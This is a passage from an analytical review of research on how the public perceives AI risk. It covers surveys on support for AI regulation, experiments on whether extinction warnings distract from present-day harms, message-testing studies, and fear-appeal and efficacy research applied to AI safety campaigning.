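If the affect heuristic operates for AI, a speaker who opens with the diseases AI might cure, as Dario Amodei did, may also make the danger sound smaller. The relevant feeling probably varies with the subject. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, randomly assigned Americans to read about advances in AI or in other science, and readers trusted the AI advances less. Fear was the main reason in linguistics, and a difference in excitement was the main reason in medicine.

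### Averages and individuals

Risk and benefit alone accounted for 96.5% of the variation in how positively people rated Brauner and colleagues' 71 statements. Social science studies of individuals almost never produce a figure that high. This one is high partly because each of the 71 data points is an average over many people.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made this his main objection to the paradigm. He argued that a hazard's qualities predict its average perceived risk very well but predict one person's judgement of it poorly. Another invented example shows how both can be true. Four different people rate each of three hazards, first for dread and then for risk.

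| Hazard | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 5, 5 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Flying | 6, 6 | 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Nuclear power | 7, 7 | 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each hazard's average dread and average perceived risk have a correlation of 1. Across the 12 individual pairs of ratings, the correlation is 0.14, so dread accounts for only 2% of the variation in perceived risk. Among the four people who rated nuclear power, the two ratings are unrelated. Averaging cancels out the differences between people and leaves only the differences between hazards.

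Real raters disagree about hazards. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among the 2013 participants was 0.37 on how risky the hazards were and less than 0.3 on how much safer the hazards should be.

Defenders of the paradigm have two replies. First, they want to explain why people treat nuclear power differently from bicycles, and average ratings for each hazard are the right data for that. Fox-Glassman and Weber concede that averages hide detail and probably make people look more consistent than they are, but still find a broad look at many hazards useful. Second, a single answer on a seven-point scale is a noisy measure, so the weak individual correlations understate the real link. If half the variation in each rating is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 will show up as 0.3.

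For AI messages, Sjöberg's objection weakens the explanation more than the prediction. An experiment that compares a warning about extinction with one about job loss also compares averages, so average ratings of hazards may well predict which warning gains more support. But they can't show that dread is the reason, or that making a particular voter dread AI more would change what she wants from government.

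### Who supports rules for AI

Evidence about individuals has to come from surveys that measure both perceived risk and support for rules in the same people. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed survey answers that 1,099 American adults gave from May to July 2023. They measured perceived risk as average agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. Agreement was lowest for extinction (3.9) and highest for harm to future generations (5.1).

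Two measures of support for rules used the same scale. One covered slowing AI development, and the other covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. Perceived risk correlated with support for slowdowns at 0.60 and with support for bans at 0.64. Both correlations are strong for individual answers.

Bullock and colleagues then estimated how much each attitude predicts support, holding constant the other attitudes, exposure to AI, and characteristics such as age, sex, income and politics. Each figure below is the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in an attitude.

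| Attitude | Support for slowing down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI products | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor of support. People who score 1.6 points higher on the seven-point risk scale typically score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing down and one point higher on support for bans.

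More trust in government goes with more support for rules only when other attitudes, such as trust in companies and AI, are held constant. Taken alone, the government measure has almost no correlation with support for either kind of rule. On the single question of how far people trust governments, those with more trust were *less* keen on slowdowns (−0.28) and bans (−0.20). This is because people who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies (0.68) and AI products (0.62), and people who trusted those wanted fewer restrictions. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) also found that trust in government went with trust in AI, in a survey of 3,235 people in Britain and Japan. A campaigner who looked only for voters who trust the government would therefore find fewer allies than the table suggests.

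Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government also ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the link between trust and support for slowdowns fell by half, from 0.16 to 0.08. The three-question measure may therefore partly reflect a belief that rules can work.

People who expect a specific harm from AI do not always want stricter safety rules. For *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, Vesely and Kim (2024) surveyed 2,864 people in Spain and Germany in September 2023, and more than 60% in each country wanted much stricter safety oversight of commercial AI research. Those who expected AI to replace more workers in their own occupation were slightly less supportive, with a correlation of −0.16 in both countries. Vesely and Kim suggest that these workers may prefer laws that directly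 address jobs, or may think that safety rules would make AI more trusted and speed up its adoption. Some may also not be afraid of AI, since Pickering and colleagues found that people in Japan who expected it to take their jobs trusted it more.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political leaning and on whether they thought the European Union's planned AI rules were adequate.

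### Why raising fear might not raise support

Bullock and colleagues say their data could not test cause and effect, so the figure of 0.49 for slowdowns does not show that fear leads people to support a slowdown, or that a frightening message would persuade them to.

Supporting safety rules may lead people to see AI as more dangerous. For example, someone who wants to rein in technology companies for political reasons has a motive to rate their products as dangerous. The same question of cause and effect arises in research on nuclear power, where *Searching for New Directions for Energy Policy* compares three causal models of how risk perception, attitude and behaviour are connected.

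A third factor, such as general wariness of new technology, may lead people both to see AI as risky and to support strict rules. Suppose half the population is wary of new technology, and in that half 80% see AI as a high risk and 80% want a ban. In the other half, both figures are 30%. Even if the two opinions are unrelated within each half, so that perceived risk has no influence on support, a pollster would find that 66% of those who see a high risk want a ban, compared with 41% of everyone else. Bullock and colleagues controlled for demographics and three kinds of trust, but not for general wariness of novelty. Vesely and Kim measured something close to it, and found that people who wait for others to try new inventions first were more supportive of strict oversight in both countries studied. The affect heuristic gives another reason to expect a shared cause, because a general bad feeling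 about AI could produce both a high risk rating and support for a ban.

Some people's tendency to agree with any statement may inflate the correlation too. Respondents rated "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" at 4.9 on average and the opposite statement, "I oppose", at 3.4. The two averages would add up to 8 if everyone had answered consistently, but they add up to 8.3, so some people probably agreed with both. The same people would tend to agree that AI will cause extinction and that governments should ban it.

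A message can also change more than one belief at once. A frightening video might raise a viewer's sense of danger while lowering her confidence that any government could cope, and confidence in government's ability to regulate is one of the factors associated with support for safety rules.

Even if the 0.49 association were entirely causal, a message that raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations would raise support for slowing down by only about 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.15 points on a seven-point scale.

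## Extinction or present-day harm as the subject

Since 2023, campaigners have argued over whether to lead with human extinction or present-day harms. Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find versions of this argument in a 2023 Nature editorial and in remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. Other people fear an AI catastrophe but think warnings of extinction fail to move the public. MIRI disagrees with both groups and wants to state the danger plainly.

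If the critics are right, people who hear about extinction will worry less about bias or job loss. If the pragmatists are right, those people will be slow to act. If MIRI is right, many of them will change their minds once someone makes the case without hedging.

### Whether extinction headlines reduce concern about other harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' prediction, which they call the distraction hypothesis, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 paid participants from the research platform Prolific, none of whom took part twice. Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans.

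In each study, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI catastrophes, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

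Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this "capability" question mixed two judgements, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

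Extinction headlines made readers rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a single step while the rest stay put. Study 3 also used a ten-point version of the question, on which the rise was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale.

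Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, enough for three or four to look significant by chance, so they adjusted their p-values upwards. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. After this adjustment, the two results on the five-point scale were still significant, but the one on the ten-point scale was not.

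The distraction hypothesis concerns ratings of immediate harms, so the table compares these ratings between people who read extinction headlines and people who read nothing.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
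| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects of extinction headlines are positive, including the only one that is clearly significant after adjustment. The effects would be negative if the headlines distracted people from present-day harms.

The exception, the fall in Study 2, only just misses significance and is psychologically plausible, since a biased hiring program might well seem less important next to the end of humanity. But the same rating rose slightly in Study 3, which had more participants. The 95% confidence interval for that result, calculated from the published estimate and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. The studies weren't identical, since half the Study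 2 participants were British and each of them rated only one statement of each kind, so a small contrast effect remains possible under some conditions.

People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, even after reading extinction headlines. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the experiments, Gilardi says people are "much more worried about present risks". The ratings support a narrower claim, because people rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, and someone can worry about a danger without thinking it likely. The likelihood question also covered only the next ten years, so anyone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 would have rated it unlikely.

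Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies, including support for a petition on responsible AI development, willingness to sign one and, from Study 2 onward, support for AI governance and policies. Their article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact. It is good evidence about what people believe after reading a few headlines, but it doesn't show whether extinction warnings win support for safety rules. The published tests also show only how extinction headlines affect concern about immediate harms, not whether talk of bias and job loss makes people take extinction less seriously.

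### Distraction in politics

Many critics worry less about individual readers than about governments, companies and newspapers, and no survey respondent can answer for those. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this version of the argument from articles and interviews. Talk of existential risk supposedly has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
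- It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

According to the argument, anything with these effects distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues examined several supposed effects of talk about extinction, asking whether each one happens, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm about AI. Executives in other industries, including tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates, usually while playing down the risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest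 models.

They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accepted that there are some trade-offs. For example, a regulator might focus on removing biased data from training sets, which may do little to prevent a loss of control.

Newsom's bills show that politicians kept dealing with present harms while others were talking about extinction. They do not show whether politicians would have done more without that talk, because there is no control group of governments to compare them with. Critics have the same problem in proving that distraction happened. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, also works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the simple claim that extinction talk distracts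 individuals, but leave open its effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Which messages Americans find most compelling

The strongest support for the pragmatists comes from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Its study *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

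The poll used maximum difference scaling, in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst items from short lists. Each respondent saw 15 screens, each showing four messages chosen at random from a set of 18, and picked the most and least compelling message on each screen. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample.

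The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. The counts below are invented.

| Message about | Shown | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3,500 | 1,300 | 500 | (1,300 − 500) / 3,500 = +0.23 |
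| Children | 3,500 | 1,150 | 550 | (1,150 − 550) / 3,500 = +0.17 |
| Weapons | 3,500 | 900 | 850 | (900 − 850) / 3,500 = +0.01 |
| Extinction | 3,500 | 550 | 1,400 | (550 − 1,400) / 3,500 = −0.24 |

Analysts often fit a statistical model to the choices instead of counting them, but both methods usually rank the messages in much the same order. Having people choose between messages, rather than rate each one from 1 to 7, prevents them from calling every message compelling.

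In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest and messages about children came second. The three messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract is slightly too strong in describing it as the worst theme "across all demographics".

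With only three messages per theme, one bad message can pull down the theme's average. This happened with the mental health theme, where a message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality did very badly. Without it, the theme's average was zero. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction.

### Why a compelling message may not change minds

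Maximum difference scores are relative. Every screen produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all the messages add up to zero. A score below zero means that a message did worse than the average message on the list, not that it repels people. Suppose that in one country the jobs message would raise support for mandatory safety testing by 12 points and the extinction message would raise it by 8. In another, the jobs message would raise support by 1 point and the extinction message would lower it by 3. People in both countries could make the same choices on the 15 screens, yet campaigners should use both messages in the first country and only the jobs message in the second.

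Even the ranking of messages may mislead, because people are judging how persuasive a message seems, which may differ from how much it changes their own opinions. Communication researchers disagree about how much this matters. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between the two and recommended using such judgements to plan campaigns. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019), an essay, argues that correlations of this kind cannot show that messages rank in the same order on perceived persuasiveness as on actual effect.

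A small invented example shows why. Three people read message A, rate its persuasiveness at 7, 5 and 3, and then rate their support for a rule at 6, 4 and 2. Three others read message B, rate its persuasiveness at 6, 4 and 2, and rate their support at 7, 5 and 3. Across all six people, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.83, because people who like a message also tend to like the rule. But A has a higher average persuasiveness rating than B (5 against 4), while B produces more support on average (5 against 4). A campaigner who relied on the persuasiveness ratings would choose A, the message that produces less support.

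Measuring people's attitudes after they read a message avoids this problem. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* found, across 317 studies, that messages that were better at changing attitudes were generally better at changing intentions and behaviour too. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour when AI chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 people, sometimes to sign real petitions or give money to charity.

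Seismic's focus groups also suggest that the most compelling theme may not be the most mobilising. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. This fits Vesely and Kim's finding that fear for jobs in one's own occupation is not associated with greater support for safety oversight.

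### Three explanations for the low ranking of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with things unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that these explanations are inferred, because nobody had tested the mechanisms on AI messages. Their own results fit some of these explanations better than others.

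The idea that people turn away from reminders of death fits the evidence badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction concern mass death, and they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. When focus groups discussed children, they kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who had died by suicide and whose cases had put chatbots in the news. If the idea were right, the groups should have avoided these cases. The paper also praises *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, for changing public opinion. It says the film worked because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. That explanation is about familiarity and has little to do with fear of death.

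Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined reactions to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. It found that 59% of people agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common objection, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems should come first. Some may have used this as an excuse because they can't bear to think about extinction, but many people readily think about the end of the world. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, which found that many people believe the end will come soon.

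The second explanation is that people who underestimate exponential growth find scenarios such as *AI 2027* unrealistic, because these depend on AI speeding up its own development. This may be true, but the message test didn't compare an extinction message that relied on accelerating progress with one that didn't. Forecasts of mass unemployment depend on the same acceleration, so the bias should make those less convincing too.

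The third explanation is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. It fits the top of the ranking well, since most people have a job or a child, or know someone who does. But respondents aged 65 and over, most of whom have presumably retired, responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, and people without children ranked the children theme second. The effect can explain these results only if "self" includes grandchildren, nephews and neighbours. By that definition, human extinction should also relate to the self, since it would kill all of these people.

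People may respond differently to the themes because some harms are easier to picture or seem more likely. Hoes and Gilardi's respondents thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, and that alone could explain a preference for a message about jobs. The Seismic test can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly tested what happens when a remote risk starts to feel personal, though they did not study AI risk. Participants spent a few minutes writing a story, with suggestions from an AI system, about their own life after something went wrong. In one experiment (1,007 people), they imagined waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other (894 people), they imagined that a cyberattack had knocked out satellites. For comparison, some participants read an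 expert's story on the same issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading an expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
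| Support for policy, compared with reading an expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for policy rose strongly only in the satellite experiment. Some of that difference may be because Ashkinaze and colleagues used a longer and more sensitive set of questions in that experiment. They also expected satellites to be less politically divisive than science funding, and the effects were larger among people who knew little about the issue. If the results carry over to AI, campaigners can probably make an unfamiliar catastrophe feel personal, but they can't assume that people will then want new rules.

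Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the answer. The Seismic Foundation had already picked out jobs and relationships as promising themes from a survey in June 2025, and the paper presents the October test as validation of that choice. But Trippenbach and colleagues also say that warnings about extinction moved them to act, and they want rules that would also prevent a catastrophe. Their conclusion that other people respond differently goes against their own experience, which makes it somewhat more believable. It would be more believable still if someone without a campaign to run repeated the test, especially since the original took place before insiders' warnings filled the news in September 2026.

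### An evening of plain speaking at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI summarised the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience.

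About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each range.

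That 20-point jump in the median exaggerates the change. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, so one person switching to a range above 60% can raise it from 50% to 70%. The average, calculated from the same range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept the same one.

The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

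| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The larger pattern is clearer. People who knew least changed most, which resembles what Ashkinaze and colleagues found. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might have decided that they had known very little before.

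The audience was far from typical, since people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book that predicts everyone's death. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though the researchers' question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction was already 93% before the event, so it had little room to rise and ended at 96%, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

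The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer he would like, even anonymously. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the results overstate its effect. The speaker was also one of the two people who reported the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. They have shown that an hour of argument can raise the estimates of curious people who are new to the subject, at least immediately afterward.

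*Effective AI Outreach* describes an online pilot in which participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Participants were judging their own change, just after reading material obviously meant to persuade them.

### Which disagreements remain

Much of the evidence seems contradictory only because the researchers measured different things.

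| Study | Comparison | What people reported | Result for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Extinction headlines or none, assigned at random | What AI could do, how likely harms are and how much they would matter | AI seemed more capable of catastrophe, with no consistent fall in concern about other harms |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages against one another | Which message was most and least compelling | Least compelling theme |
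| Kestin and Soares | The same volunteers before and after a talk | Probability of extinction or permanent loss of power | Average estimate rose by about 6 points |

An extinction message rated the least compelling of 18 can still make AI seem more dangerous than no message would. It can also impress people who attend a lecture to hear it, even if the average respondent is unimpressed. Even if people find jobs more compelling than extinction, hearing about extinction doesn't necessarily make them care less about jobs.

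A campaign can mention both present-day harm and extinction, so the practical advice conflicts less than the slogans do. The research firm Engagious tested this approach on groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends beginning with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing catastrophic risks, then rules. Participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The groups were small and there was no control group, so the recommended order is more a suggestion than a measured effect.

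The main disagreement is over which rules each subject leads people to want. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about a child's death will lead to testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that it might lead only to parental controls and age limits. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, and a parent worried about chatbots has no obvious reason to ask for that. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to read about extinction, harm to children or nothing, then asking them all about age limits, mandatory testing and a halt. Hoes and Gilardi came closest, since they randomly assigned participants and asked about AI governance, but the results in their article are about how dangerous people think AI is.

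## Fear, hope and the belief that rules can work

Someone who accepts that AI could cause human extinction may still not ask for safety rules, because she doubts any rule would help. Researchers have studied a similar problem for more than sixty years in campaigns about smoking, drunk driving, HIV and cancer. In this research, a fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by showing them a threat, and efficacy is the belief that an action would work and that people can carry it out. With AI the action is usually a law, so efficacy also depends on whether people think governments can write and enforce one.

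This research is relevant to the disagreement between MIRI and the incrementalists over how frightening a warning should be. Many fear appeal researchers think it matters more whether the warning comes with a remedy people believe will work.

### Witte's model of fear appeals

The communication researcher Kim Witte set out the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Earlier theories explained why more frightening messages often persuaded more people, but not why some had the opposite effect. Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) applied the model to environmental and technological dangers.

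In the model, a person who receives a warning makes two judgements. She first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she stops there and does nothing. Witte's example is radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. In 1988 the American authorities said 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but hardly anyone responded, because people thought radon was not very serious and their own homes had less of it than average.

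People who think a threat is serious then judge whether the recommended action would work, which Witte calls response efficacy, and whether they could do it, which is self-efficacy. For example, a woman who believes that sunscreen prevents skin cancer and that she can remember to wear it will try to control the danger. If she believes it is already too late for her, she will try to control her fear instead, and may avoid the subject, play down the risk or decide that the message is manipulative.

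Perceived threat therefore determines how strongly a person responds, and perceived efficacy determines whether she acts or defends herself. People switch from action to defence when threat exceeds efficacy, which Witte calls the critical point. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. People score threat and efficacy from 1 to 7, and the size of the response equals the threat score, with a positive sign for action and a negative sign for defence.

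| Perceived threat | Response if efficacy is 1 | Response if efficacy is 4 | Response if efficacy is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| 6 | −6 | −6 | +6 |

In the middle column, making a mild warning somewhat more frightening leads to more action, but going further suddenly leads to denial. When an audience firmly believes in the remedy, more fear always leads to more action.

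Witte connected the model to Slovic's two factors in risk perception, suggesting that dread roughly matches perceived threat and that people feel least able to deal with unknown hazards. That puts nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology in the group with high threat and low efficacy. AI described as an extinction risk would presumably belong there too, so by Witte's reasoning a warning about extinction that offers no remedy should drive people into denial.

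She thought officials often made this mistake. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. A poll near two French nuclear power stations found that only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

The model fits AI awkwardly in one respect. Witte counted angry protests by people who live near a reactor as fear control, alongside denial. That makes sense in medicine, because getting angry at a leaflet about skin cancer doesn't make a patient any safer. But people can't protect themselves from an AI catastrophe by changing their habits, and campaigners for AI rules would welcome angry protests.

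### Whether fear without a remedy backfires

Researchers broadly agree that a frightening message works better when it comes with a credible remedy. They disagree about whether a message without one provokes backlash, has a weaker effect, or has no effect.

A proper test needs four groups to vary threat and efficacy separately. Suppose an experiment on AI produced these invented levels of support for mandatory safety testing.

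| | No explanation of how testing works | Explanation of how testing works |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | 64% |
| Warning | 62% | 72% |

The warning adds 2 points without the explanation and 8 points with it. The 6-point difference between these effects is the interaction, which is hard to measure because it combines the sampling error of all four groups. With 500 people in each group, its margin of error is about 8 points. Each group would need nearly 1,000 people for the confidence interval around an observed 6-point interaction to exclude zero.

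*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only studies that used this four-group design and also measured behaviour. It found just six, and in those, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) is the main evidence for the defensive half of Witte's model. Strong fear combined with a high-efficacy message changed behaviour most, while strong fear combined with a low-efficacy message produced the most defensive reactions. A defensive reaction isn't quite the same as backlash, though, because a smoker who skips a warning may smoke exactly as much as before.

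The main evidence against backlash comes from a much larger collection of studies, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, people who saw the more frightening message moved 0.29 standard deviations towards its recommendations, compared with people who saw a milder message or none. The effect was 0.43 when the message included an efficacy statement and 0.21 when it didn't (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.29). This means that about 67 in 100 people who saw a frightening message with an efficacy statement would score above the comparison group's average, and about 58 in 100 would do so without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals without efficacy statements are weaker but still work, and they could identify no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

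Results vary a lot between the experiments in their collection. In one of the larger experiments, frightening messages had almost no effect on 277 people who received no message about efficacy (−0.01) and a large effect on 278 who did (0.81). In another, with only 40 people, the effect without any efficacy message was 1.42. An average can also hide a minority who become defensive while a larger number are persuaded, so Witte and Allen's result and Tannenbaum's may both be right.

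Witte wrote that people who get no information about efficacy fall back on what they already believe, so a message that omits it does not necessarily leave them feeling helpless. Most smokers already believe that quitting would be good for their lungs, so a leaflet can leave that out. When a warning about AI mentions no remedy, readers rely on their existing opinion of Congress to judge whether rules would work.

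The better comparison is with messages that cast doubt on the remedy. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated these from messages that did not address whether it works. The paper pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and measured only intentions and behaviour.

| What the frightening message said | Comparisons | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
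|---|---|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 81 | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.37 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| The action may not work | 17 | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| The action is difficult to do | 10 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |

None of the averages is negative. Even people who heard that the remedy might fail moved towards it, about as far as people who heard nothing about whether it would work. This is fairly strong evidence against a general backlash, though it rests on few studies. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers rarely run experiments that cast doubt on a remedy because they think it unethical to lower people's confidence in something that protects them.

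The rows of the table come from different experiments on different topics, so the gap between 0.35 and 0.18 might reflect the topics instead of the statements. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore also looked at 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the efficacy information within a single study. Adding this information to a frightening message raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 standard deviations, a large effect. However, these comparisons included 2,166 people in total, about 110 each, and small studies often overestimate effects.

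Only statements that the action works made a clear difference, while statements that people were capable of it added nothing. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six earlier meta-analyses, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that information which raises self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do what is asked, is especially important. Bigsby and Albarracín acknowledge that their data can't settle this, because only one of the 84 papers they used varied self-efficacy on its own. If they are right, a campaigner for AI rules should use more of her limited space to explain how a testing requirement would catch a dangerous system, and less to say how easy it is to write to a senator.

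Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared high with moderate fear across 21 samples and found a difference of −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. Past a moderate level, extra fear seems to add little on average, though the interval is wide enough to include a moderate gain or loss. The result gives MIRI no reason to expect the starkest wording to persuade more, and it gives incrementalists no evidence that stark wording does harm.

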